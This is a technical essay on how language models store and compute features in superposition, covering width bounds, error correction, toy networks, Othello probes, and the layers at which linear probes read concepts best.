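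The largest of m independent, normally distributed errors is about √(2 ln m) times their typical size. For a million probes, that factor is 5.26, so the largest error is about 0.26. With only ten active features, a large error among them is less likely, and they read about 0.9 or higher. A threshold of 0.5 therefore sorts all million features correctly on a typical input, but about 43,000 of the million readings have errors larger than the 0.1 originally allowed.

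The same formulas give the approximate width for four different requirements, all with random directions:

| Requirement | Formula | Width |
|---|---|---|
| All readings within 0.1, on every input | 4k² ln m / 0.1² | 553,000 |
| All yes-or-no readings right, on every input | 4k² ln m / 0.5² | 22,000 |
| All readings within 0.1, on a typical input | 2k ln m / 0.1² | 28,000 |
| All yes-or-no readings right, on a typical input | 2k ln m / 0.5² | 1,100 |

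If the readout only has to work on typical inputs instead of all inputs, the required width falls by a factor of 2k, which is 20 here, and grows linearly with k instead of quadratically. So the k² in Garg and colleagues' theorems comes from requiring the readout to work for every combination of features. All these widths are for storing features that earlier layers have already computed, and computing them takes more width.

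### Every input or typical inputs

There are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten features out of a million, and a guarantee for every input has to cover all of them, though hardly any will ever occur in a text. A layer that doesn't meet this guarantee may therefore still work well on ordinary text, so the theorem doesn't rule out good linear probes in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

The guarantee matters more when someone may choose the input on purpose, as when a probe is used to catch deliberate misuse. A probe with high average accuracy can still fail in the worst case. In the 4,096-dimensional layer, suppose a page isn't French but contains exactly the ten features whose directions overlap most with the French probe. Each adds about 0.07, so the probe's output is about 0.7, well above the threshold of 0.5. Elhage and colleagues reported preliminary evidence of a link between superposition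 and adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail.

Typical-case estimates are closer to what a researcher measures with ordinary text, but they depend on assumptions about chance. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) bounds two kinds of error separately: false positives, which can occur when an absent feature receives interference from all k active features, and false negatives, which can occur when an active feature receives interference from the other k − 1. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) proves a similar result for random directions and random sets of active features, but notes that the probability is an average over both. The result therefore doesn't guarantee anything about the directions in a particular trained model, where researchers have to measure how often recovery works.

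Real features are also far from independent. A page about December, for example, is more likely to mention Christmas. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied how such correlations affect superposition. They used the presence of each of the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, excluding function words, as a feature of a passage. They trained toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues to compress each passage's list of features into a smaller layer and reconstruct it.

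Interference was often useful in these models. When "December" was active, it raised the reading for "Christmas", which was usually right because the two words tend to occur together. Words on similar subjects formed clusters, and the months formed a circle. The clusters were clear at a width of 200, weaker at 800, and clear again when training penalized large weights.

Correlations can also remove the limit on linear readouts. If two features always occur together, one dimension holds both perfectly. More generally, if all the variation in the m features lies within d dimensions, a linear readout can recover all of them with no error. Features in text only come close to meeting this condition. Prieto and colleagues found that a ReLU was still useful for removing false positives, such as a "Christmas" reading on a December page that never mentions Christmas.

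Results for independent features therefore don't reliably predict how a model will arrange related ones. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models tended to give perpendicular directions to features that occur together, and put them side by side when there wasn't enough room. Perpendicular directions would make the real interference smaller than the random estimate of 0.05, while side-by-side directions would make it larger, though often helpful.

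### Fractions of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how a layer divides its width among features. They assign feature i the fraction

Cᵢ = ⟨aᵢ, aᵢ⟩² / Σⱼ ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩²,

where the sum covers all features, including i. A feature that is perpendicular to all others gets 1, a whole dimension. Each member of an opposite pair gets 1/2, and each corner of a pentagon gets 2/5. In the earlier two-neuron layer, with warmth at (1, 0), French at (0.6, 0.8) and HTML at (0.6, −0.8), warmth gets 0.58 and the others get 0.70 each.

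Those three fractions add up to 1.97. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can't exceed d, which is 2 here. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Cᵢ is the share of feature i's variance that an optimally scaled readout along its own direction explains. Linear readouts from d numbers can't explain more than d features' worth of variance in total, which explains the limit. In the French–HTML neuron, two features share one dimension, so each has a fraction of one half, which is the R² of the best linear readout above.

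Training has to divide the layer's dimensions among features. In a simple network with squared activations, Scherlis and colleagues showed that the most important features each get a whole dimension, the least important get none, and those in between may share. Features share only if their values have heavier tails than a normal distribution. For features that are either zero or uniformly distributed around zero, this means being active less than 60 percent of the time. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features often got exactly half a dimension each, because placing two features in opposite directions along one dimension worked well over a wide range of sparsity.

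A linear regression for a rare feature can have an R² near zero even though the feature's readings stand out clearly whenever it is active. A million features in 4,096 dimensions get 0.004 of a dimension each on average, so a linear readout explains only about 0.4 percent of a feature's variance, yet a threshold sorted every feature correctly on a typical input. The R² is low because each feature is rarely active, while interference is present in every text. If exactly ten equally common features are active at a time, each is active in one text in 100,000 and has a variance of about 0.00001. The interference has a variance of 10/4,096, or about 0.0024, which is more than 200 times greater.

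The fraction also assumes that each feature is read using its own direction as the probe. If the two-neuron layer holds only warmth and French, warmth has a fraction of 0.74, but the probe (1, −0.75) reads it exactly. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) are therefore too strict when they write, in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, that a perfect linear readout is possible only if Cᵢ is 1. Scherlis and colleagues give an alternative definition that first rescales the space so that the directions spread out evenly, which gives both features a full dimension.

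According to Masip and colleagues, further training can also rotate a feature's direction. If the weights that read the feature stay the same, the readout can fail even though the feature has lost no capacity. Realigning those weights would restore the readout. If the direction rotates towards another feature's, the feature loses capacity that later layers can't restore.

### Numerical precision

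All of these limits come from the geometry of directions and the choice of decoder. If activations had unlimited precision, a single one could hold any amount of information in its digits, so width alone would not limit storage. If instead each activation lies between −R and R, and values closer together than δ are indistinguishable, a layer of width d has at most (1 + 2R/δ)^d distinguishable states.

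The worked example is far below this limit. Specifying which ten of a million features are active takes about 178 bits, while 4,096 neurons with only two distinguishable values each could carry 4,096 bits. Interference limits a linear readout long before the layer reaches its information capacity.

Rounding adds little error to each reading. If every activation in the worked example is rounded to the nearest 0.01, the typical error on a probe of length 1 is about 0.003, compared with 0.05 from interference. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, the largest noise for which the guarantee holds shrinks as 1/√(log m), where m is the number of features, so going from a million features to a trillion would reduce it by only about 30 percent.

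## What must earlier layers be able to compute before a concept can be a direction?

Before the first attention layer, the activation vector at "was" is the same in every text, because it encodes only that token. Even if the vector has plenty of room for a warmth direction, no probe can read warmth from it, because no layer has yet carried information about ice cream or coats to that token. Storage bounds such as k² log m don't cover this problem, because they take the feature values as given.

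Most of the theory uses yes-or-no features and the logical AND. For example, "this is a French web page" is the AND of "this is in French" and "this is HTML". A layer computes in superposition if it produces more new features of this kind than it has neurons.

### Why computing takes more room than storing

If the number of features active at once stays fixed, the number that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a much lower limit on computing features: for the tasks they study, a network of width d with a fixed number of layers can compute at most on the order of d²/log d.

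In one of these tasks, the network receives m input features and has to output the ANDs of m′ pairs of them, in the order of some list. The list might start with French AND HTML, followed by French AND weather. The architecture is the same for every list, so the weights alone determine which list the network computes. The proof counts the possible lists:

1. There are m′! ways to order m′ pairs (m′ × (m′ − 1) × … × 1), and each order is a different task.
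2. Different tasks need different weights, because the same weights always produce the same outputs.
3. B bits can distinguish at most 2^B settings of the weights. B must therefore be at least log₂(m′!), which is roughly m′ log₂ m′.
4. A fixed number of d × d matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, holds a constant times d² bits. So m′ log m′ can't exceed a constant times d², which limits m′ to order d²/log d.

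To compute a particular list of outputs, the weights have to record which inputs belong to which output, which takes about log₂ m′ bits per output. Storing features doesn't require this information, because almost any set of random directions will do.

The argument still works if the network makes mistakes. Adler and Shavit test the network on m′ inputs, each of which activates one of the listed pairs and nothing else. On most other inputs every AND is false, so a network that always output "false" would score well. They keep only orders that differ from one another on many of these m′ inputs, so the outputs identify the right order despite the errors. If the network may fail on a quarter of the inputs, at least (m′/2)! orders remain, and the number of bits required falls by about half.

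For d = 4,096, d²/log₂ d is about 1.4 million, but constant factors matter. A common transformer design gives a layer of this width an MLP with 16,384 neurons and about 134 million weights. At 16 bits each, these weights hold 2.1 billion bits, enough to specify roughly 86 million ANDs. The storage estimates for this width ranged from 28,000 to 6 × 10¹⁷ directions, depending on how much overlap is acceptable, so the limit on computation isn't always tighter than the limit on storage.

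The theorem concerns an architecture that must be able to compute every list, so a much smaller network may be able to compute a single list by exploiting a pattern in it. Extra layers add weights, so the limit rises with depth. The order of the outputs probably matters less inside a language model, because later layers can learn to work with whatever order they receive. Adler and Shavit give a weaker bound for unordered lists. The limit keeps the same order of magnitude for error-free networks if the list covers only a small share of the possible pairs, and loosens to order d² if it covers a sizeable share.

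A trained language model is also only one function, so Adler and Shavit suggest applying the bound to all the functions an architecture could learn from different training texts. If every reordering of a text of r words led to a different function, the weights would need on the order of r log r bits. Adler and Shavit leave this for future work.

They also construct networks that come close to the limit, with about √m′ · log m′ neurons. In the simplest case, each AND has its own random set of neurons, and the weights route both of its inputs there. Each neuron adds the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it fires only when both are present. Another step averages over the set and removes the noise from overlapping sets. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later found this kind of routing in small networks trained by gradient descent. The construction assumes at most two active inputs. Allowing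 k active inputs multiplies the number of neurons needed by about k·2^k · log m, and k·2^k is 10,240 for k = 10.

### Every AND at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, by Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, considers a task with no list to specify. Given m features, one MLP layer has to make the AND of every pair linearly accessible. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Hänni and colleagues share the neurons instead:

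1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. After the ReLU, its activation is 0 if at most one feature in its subset is active, 1 if two are, 2 if three are, and so on.
3. To read the AND of two features, average the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each connects to a random 5 percent of the features. French and HTML then share about 25 neurons. On a French HTML page with no other active features, all 25 have an activation of 1, so the reading is 1. On a non-HTML French page about the weather, a shared neuron fires only if it is also connected to the weather feature. About 5 percent of them are, so the reading is typically 0.05. Each further active feature adds about 0.05. When only a few features are active, a threshold of one half gets nearly every AND right,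 and the layer has only one neuron for every 50 ANDs.

For a fixed number of active features, the width that guarantees an error below ε grows only as a power of log m, divided by ε². But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the power is eight. For a million features, log₂⁸ m alone is about 25 billion, so the formula gives little information about layers of realistic size.

If the input features are in superposition, each neuron also collects interference from every feature it reads, and the required width d grows roughly as √m. Those d neurons compute about m²/2 ANDs, which is on the order of d⁴. This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's limit because computing all pairs is a single fixed task. The weights don't have to specify a list of ANDs, and each neuron can read a random subset of the features. If the next layer has to pick out particular ANDs and put them in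 a particular order, its weights must contain that information, and the limit applies again.

### Keeping errors small

Inferring warmth from a page probably takes several steps, each using the results of earlier ones. Linear separability is a poor standard for those intermediate results. According to a theorem by Hänni and colleagues, two features can each be linearly separable even though no MLP layer, however wide, makes their AND linearly separable. In their example, the activation vectors (x, y) fill a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. One feature is present if x is positive, and the other if y is positive. They argue that a readout for the AND would have to be infinitely steep, because vectors just inside and just outside the AND region can be arbitrarily close together.

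The example doesn't quite work. The smaller of x and y is positive exactly when both are, and three ReLU neurons can compute it:

min(x, y) = ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) − ReLU(y − x).

The theorem holds if x = 0 counts as "present" for one feature and y = 0 counts as "absent" for the other, but it then depends entirely on vectors that lie exactly on the boundary. The steepness argument proves the more useful result that no MLP layer can make this AND linearly *accessible*, because the reading would have to jump from near 0 to near 1 between neighbouring vectors, and a layer with finite weights can't do that. At (0.001, 0.9), the formula gives a reading of 0.001, which would be lost in even a little interference.

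Accessible features have small errors too, and these can grow exponentially as layers build on one another. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate layers of ANDs with error-correcting layers, which work as follows:

1. Each feature has a random set of neurons, with a random sign for each neuron.
2. The layer reads every feature from the incoming vector and adds the reading, with the right sign, to that feature's neurons.
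3. It rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

A few ReLUs can do the rounding. For example, 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3) is 0 for any x up to 1/3 and 1 for any x from 2/3 upwards. If a neuron belongs to one active feature with a positive sign, and interference adds 0.2, its total of 1.2 becomes exactly 1. This relies on the features being yes-or-no, so the method doesn't carry over directly to concepts that come in degrees. A warmth of 0.8, for instance, would also become 1.

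Rounding fails when the errors at a neuron add up to more than 1/3. This limits a network of width d to about d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 262,000 when d is 4,096. Within that limit, a network with 2L layers can carry out L successive layers of logic on nearly all inputs that have few active features. Half of its layers remove errors, leaving fewer to compute concepts. Hänni and colleagues only sketch the proof for deep networks.

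If language models correct errors in a similar way, small changes to an activation vector should have little effect in most directions and more effect along feature directions. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in six open language models by rotating an early activation vector towards a chosen direction and recording the angle at which activations near the end of the model changed substantially. Their candidate features included wealth and gender. The gender direction was the average difference in activations between paired sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

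Small rotations had little effect, as the theory predicts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then compared single directions with mixtures of two, and summarized the result with an exponent p. After allowing for how sensitive the model is to each direction, p is 2 if only the overall size of a change matters, and larger if the model is especially sensitive to single directions. For wealth and gender in Google's Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.40, so an equal mixture needed a change about 6 percent larger than p = 2 would predict. Random directions gave a p of about 2. The effect is small, and nobody knows whether the candidate directions are the model's own features, but the effect fits the prediction and appeared in all six models.

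### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

Constructions show what weights could do, but training may never produce such weights. Three papers, all co-authored by Stefan Heimersheim, tested whether it does on nearly the same small network and reached different conclusions.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. Its inputs are 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and for each input x it should output x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix maps each input to a direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The 50 neurons add their results to the stream, and the matrix's transpose reads the outputs.

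Fifty neurons can compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower error than this and spread each function over several neurons. Dan Braun and colleagues called the result "compressed computation". They avoided "computation in superposition" because they suspected, but couldn't establish, that the solution depended less on sparse inputs than that term implies.

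Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low error to a side effect of the design. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03. When the residual stream carries an input straight through to its output, it therefore adds small amounts of the other inputs. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the whole set-up is equivalent to training the 50 neurons alone to produce

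ReLU(x) + Mx,

where x is now the list of all 100 inputs and the matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed. The neurons could therefore reduce the error by fitting Mx, without computing more than 50 ReLUs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. That solution has an average squared error of 1/12 per active input, because it makes no error on half of the functions and an average error of 1/6 on the others. When they replaced M with random matrices, the network's error fell as the typical entry grew to about 0.03, then rose for larger entries.

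To check whether the mixing had only helped training find a good solution that would then work without it, they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without any. The error went straight back to that of the simple solution. But they could not fully explain how the network uses M. A network they built by hand from M beat the simple solution but not the trained network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also notes that their curves come from single runs.

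Removing the mixing does not by itself lead to shared neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the direct path through the residual stream and trained the network with only the ReLUs. With the usual squared error, it again learned half of the functions and ignored the others. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

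The exponent determines how much a large error counts. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total when squared. With fourth powers, the single large error counts a hundred times as much, so making small errors on every function gives a lower loss than ignoring some functions. Every tested exponent above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect. The solution with sharing had a fourth-power loss about 26 times lower than the best solution without it.

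The trained weights formed a simple code in which each input had strong positive weights to between five and seven neurons, and each neuron received such weights from 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether the choice of neurons identifies the input, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one input to another input's neurons. The network's largest output switched to the second input for every pair they tried. When they replaced the weights with one value for strong connections, one for all others and one scale for the readout, the loss was only 13 percent higher.

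This looks much like the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, although the network computes ReLUs of single inputs, not ANDs. When a single input is active and positive, the network outputs only about 81 percent of the correct value, because smaller outputs reduce interference with inactive functions.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* found the same dependence on the loss in 400 small networks with different widths, numbers of features and levels of sparsity. After training on the fourth power of the error, interference under the best linear readout was within 0.02 percent of the theoretical minimum. After training on squared error, it was 19 to 32 times the minimum. Squared error doesn't always prevent superposition, since the toy models of Elhage and colleagues used it and still *stored* features that way. Language models train on the log-probability of the next token instead, so neither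 result settles how much they compute in superposition.

### What a random layer already makes readable

An MLP layer can make some new features linearly accessible without training. Hänni and colleagues proved that, if few features are active at once, a sufficiently wide layer with random weights and no biases does this for the AND of every pair of features.

In the French and HTML example, the neurons can be split into those whose random weights for the two features have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. The readout subtracts the second group's average activation from the first's and multiplies the result by a constant.

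If only French is active, the HTML weights have no effect, so the difference between the two groups' average activations is close to zero. If both features are active, their weights reinforce each other in one group and partly cancel in the other. For normally distributed weights with a variance of 1, the averages after the ReLU are about 0.80 and 0.33. Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives a reading of about 1 when both features are present. With 4,096 neurons and no other active features, the typical error is around 0.05, and it grows as more features become active.

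The same layer also makes XOR ("exactly one of the two") readable, as long as the original features are still readable, because XOR equals French + HTML − 2·(French AND HTML). This may explain why Samuel Marks found in 2024 that linear probes could read XORs of arbitrary features in language models, which was puzzling because a model seems unlikely to have a use for all of them. Hänni and colleagues suggest that such combinations may be readable even if no later layer uses them, and for the same reason they advise caution about the features that SAEs find.

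A random layer only combines features that are already accessible in its input. It can't produce a warmth feature at "was" if no information about the weather has reached that token. When the input features are accessible, a successful probe for their combination is weak evidence that training taught the model to compute it. Researchers can check by training the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights, either throughout or only in the layer before the probe. If the probe does equally well on the copy, its success is not evidence about what the model learned to compute in the randomized layers.

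## At what depth do trained models hold concepts linearly?

To find out where a trained model makes a concept linearly readable, researchers train a separate linear probe on each layer's activations and compare the scores. The Othello model mentioned earlier shows how it can be misleading to read the resulting curve as a record of upstream capacity, with low scores while the layers are still computing the concept and high scores once they have finished.

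### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They never gave the model a board or the rules, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

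The linear probes got at least 20 percent of squares wrong at every layer, compared with 27 to 29 percent on a network with random weights. MLP probes, which have a hidden layer of ReLU neurons, got as few as 1.7 percent wrong on the trained model, but about 26 percent on the random network. The trained model was evidently tracking the board, and Li and colleagues concluded that it did so in a non-linear form.

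Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same model and changed the labels. They asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Their probes had these accuracies, in percent:

| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
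| Linear: black, white or empty | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| MLP: black, white or empty | 88.6 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 94.8 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

At the start of the residual stream, the linear black–white probe scored only 62 percent.

A disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is Black. If we write each fact as +1 or −1, the colour is their product, which no weighted sum of the two can compute, though an MLP probe can. The scores fit this explanation. About 53 percent of squares are empty on average, so a probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would score about 76 percent.

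This is another instance of the XOR problem. A random MLP layer can make XORs linearly readable when few features are active, but dozens of Othello squares are occupied at once, which may be why the XORs did not become linearly readable in the Othello model.

Li and colleagues were right that colour is not linearly readable in this model, but wrong to infer that the board isn't either. The rules are the same for both players, so a model that represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" can use one set of weights to predict either player's moves. Four layers were enough to compute the board as a set of directions, though someone who saw only the flat black–white curve might have concluded that eight were too few.

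These accuracies are per square. If the errors were independent, the layer-4 probe would get all 64 squares right on only about half of boards, and the layer-6 probe on about 77 percent. Small differences in probe accuracy can therefore matter even when accuracy is high, if a later layer depends on the whole board.

Some facts about the board become readable earlier in the model than others. Which squares are empty depends only on which moves have been played, and attention can copy that information between tokens. A linear probe for empty squares scored 76.8 percent before the first attention layer and 98.9 percent right after it, before any MLP had run. Identifying which discs the latest move flipped takes more computation. Probes for flipped discs were measured by F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, and scored 86 at layer 1 and a peak of 97 at layer 5.

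### Comparing linear and non-linear probes

If an MLP probe does no better than a linear one on the same activations, researchers usually take this as evidence that the model holds the concept linearly. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran this test on the names of places and dated events. At 60 percent of Llama-2-70B's depth, a linear probe explained 91.1 percent of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world, and an MLP probe with 256 neurons explained 92.6 percent. For the dates of news headlines, the linear probe explained 74.6 percent and the MLP probe 73.9 percent.

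In the smaller Llama-2-7B, the MLP probe scored 46.7 percent on headlines, well below the linear probe's 56.4 percent. An MLP with 256 neurons can imitate any linear probe with one or two outputs, so the lower score must come from the difficulty of fitting the MLP. When labelled data is limited, an MLP probe's failure to outperform a linear one is therefore weaker evidence of linearity.

A large gain over a linear probe is ambiguous too. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe for DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions reached only 32 percent accuracy, while an attention probe, which learns which tokens to read, reached 88 percent. This is probably because the model doesn't keep its answer at every token. If so, the gap reflects where the information is, and the answer could still be stored as a direction at the tokens that hold it.

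The probe may also learn the concept from its labels rather than find it in the model. Gurnee and Tegmark give the example of a model that has one yes-or-no direction for each country and represents nothing else about geography. A linear probe for latitude can learn each country's latitude from its labels and add up the directions, weighting each by that latitude. It then puts every city at the centre of its country and scores well, although the model represents no latitudes.

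Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the training data for a probe that predicts location. They measured error as the fraction of other places that the probe puts closer to a city's true location than the city itself, so chance is 0.5. In Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for places in countries the probe had never seen. The probe tended to put these places in the right direction relative to other places, but not at the right coordinates. They took this as weak evidence that the model represents location, since broader regional features could produce the same result.

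Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to guard against memorization. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers give every word a random label, drawn with the same frequencies as the real labels. In a part-of-speech task, "walked" might always count as a noun. A probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control, so a probe with 95 percent accuracy on the real task and 40 percent on the control has a selectivity of 55 points.

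*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) used control tasks with linear and MLP probes at every layer of 25 models. Linear probes for English inflection, such as past tense or plural, were roughly 90 to 100 percent accurate throughout, with a selectivity of 40 to 60 points. For a word's base form ("walk" for "walked"), their accuracy started at 80 to 100 percent and fell with depth. In Turkish it fell from 95 to 25 percent. The MLP probes were slightly more accurate on base forms at most depths but less selective, so some of their advantage probably came from memorization.

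Selectivity for base forms was close to zero, which Li and Subramani interpret as a sign that the probes relied on surface correlations. But the control task measures how well an activation vector identifies the word, and a word's identity mostly determines its base form, so the real and control scores would be close even in a layer that encoded word identity perfectly.

Control tasks also fail to detect a probe that computes a concept with a simple rule. Random labels have no rule to learn, so the Othello MLP probe could do badly on them and still compute colour from "mine" and the player to move. High selectivity rules out memorization, but it doesn't show that the model had already combined the two.

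Two papers from 2026 compare linear and non-linear probes across depth. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, non-linear probes for direction and orientation were more accurate, but the accuracy of both kinds rose over layers 1 to 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and fell over layers 21 to 28. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* examined how a 42-layer model uses its written reasoning. Both kinds of probe detected whether the model had bypassed that reasoning with about 80 percent accuracy, but on a three-way classification the non-linear (MLP) probe was about 7 points better across the layers.

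*Refit the Probe* (2026), which includes small models that track matching brackets, found that an MLP probe gained at most 0.75 points over a linear probe at the layer where the tracked state became readable, and more in earlier layers. This pattern would fit a model that first gathers the information it needs and then writes the result as a direction. The MLP probe could also produce this pattern by doing the last step of the computation itself.

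### Where the scores are highest

For many abstract concepts, the scores are highest near the middle layers. Lee and colleagues review work in which linear probing and steering for sentiment both peaked in the middle layers and then declined. In a 28-layer model, probing and steering worked best at layer 15 for a group of concepts including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern for the truth of statements in Llama-3-8B, where the information disappears or stops being linearly separable in later layers.

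Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted models to write as each of 552 US politicians. They then trained linear probes on the output of individual attention heads to predict a liberal–conservative score based on voting records. Many heads in layers 10 to 20 gave correlations of around 0.8. The best head in the 32-layer Llama-2-7b-chat was in layer 15, with a correlation of 0.854, compared with 0.855 for the best non-linear probe. In Vicuna-7b, the best head was in layer 24. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found the best head for political stance in layer 30 of LLaMA-3.1-8B, with an accuracy of 90 percent.

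A head's output is only what that head adds to the residual stream. The stream can keep the political information that a head in layer 15 added, even if no head in layer 25 adds it again. So a decline across heads in later layers doesn't show that the whole activation vector loses the concept.

Concepts are often easiest to read linearly in the middle layers, but this pattern is far from universal. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for place and time rose smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Othello accuracy hardly falls, from 99.6 percent at layer 6 to 99.5 at layer 7. Inflection is readable throughout, and in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), the topics of scientific abstracts became more separable all the way to the final layers.

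Token identity follows almost the opposite curve. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider et al., 2026) trained linear probes to recover the input token from its activation vector. The probes were most accurate in the earliest layers, where the vector is still close to the token's fixed embedding, and least accurate around the middle. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end.

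Rizwan and colleagues also tested whole-sentence vectors on classification and retrieval, and those scores dipped at 40 to 60 percent of depth as well. This is evidence against the idea that the middle layers lose the exact word to make room for its meaning. Most models scored highest in their last few layers, though not always in the very last. Middle layers can evidently be good for reading sentiment or truth but poor for sorting sentences by meaning.

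### Theory at the end, evidence in the middle

These results are surprising given the proofs by Jiang and colleagues, which cover only the final layer. In the papers that Lee and colleagues surveyed, non-linear representations appeared most often in the last layers. Lee and colleagues consider the reason an open problem.

Part of the answer may be that the proofs and the probes concern different kinds of concept. Jiang and colleagues study concepts that distinguish possible next tokens, such as "king" and "queen". Probes usually look for a property of the text so far, such as whether a statement is true. The final vector needs to encode such a property only to the extent that it affects the next token. If the next word is almost certainly "the", the model can predict it even if the final vector doesn't encode how warm the day is.

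The depth at which a concept appears also depends on the linear readout used. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding to earlier layers. In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, it recovered no correct answers in layers 0 to 15 for any of five kinds of prompt. Accuracy rose sharply over layers 18 to 24. For prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", it peaked at 71 percent in layer 24. By this measure, linear structure does appear near the end of the model, as the theory predicts.

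A trained MLP reader got 91 percent of the answers right at layer 5 on the day-of-the-week and similar prompts. Billa attributes the logit lens's delay to non-linear encoding, because a learned correction to the lens made the answers appear only two to five layers earlier. But neither version of the lens is a linear probe trained for these particular answers, which might lie along directions that the unembedding doesn't use. The MLP reader could also have learned in training that Thursday follows Wednesday, instead of decoding an answer already present at layer 5.

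Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, offer a more general explanation. They tested the layers of several kinds of language model on 32 tasks such as classification and clustering, and the best middle layers beat the last by 2 to 16 percent on average. They relate this to how widely the vectors for a text's tokens spread across different directions. To measure the spread, they take the matrix of dot products between the vectors and divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them, which gives shares pᵢ. The entropy is then

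S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

S is 0 if all the vectors lie along one line, and ln 8 (about 2.1) if they spread evenly over eight directions.

In the Pythia language models, entropy dips in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues argue that these layers discard noise but keep useful information, and that the last layer then specializes in prediction. They attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it. An autoregressive image model was also most accurate in its intermediate layers, while four image models with other training objectives were most accurate in their final layers.

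Some results don't fit this account. BERT, a non-autoregressive language model, also had middle layers that outperformed its last layer, although its entropy stayed high. The weak middle region that Rizwan and colleagues found coincides with the dip in entropy, where we would expect the best representations. The two groups tested different models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Compression wouldn't explain linearity. Points on a circle span only two dimensions, so their entropy is low, yet position around the circle is not a linear feature. As Lee and colleagues note, Skean and colleagues explain why middle layers give better representations, but not why those representations are linear.

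*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews evidence that the first and last layers handle a particular language and the middle layers handle concepts. In multilingual models, for example, the correlation between representations of different languages grew until about three-quarters of the way through the layers and then declined. This would help explain why concepts fade near the end, as the model turns them into particular words, but not why the middle layers represent them as directions.

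### What the curves reveal about upstream capacity

When a linear probe does worse after the middle layers, the model has probably overwritten the concept's direction or crowded it with other features, because training didn't reward keeping the concept readable. The decline can't come from a shortage of upstream capacity, because a layer can preserve a direction in the residual stream by adding nothing along it. If the first 15 layers of a model can write warmth as a direction, then the first 28 can too.

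A rise in probe accuracy is more informative. If the controls make it unlikely that the probe memorized the answers or computed the concept itself, the rise puts an upper limit on how many layers the concept needs. The true number may be much lower, since a 28-layer model doesn't have to compute the concept in as few layers as possible.

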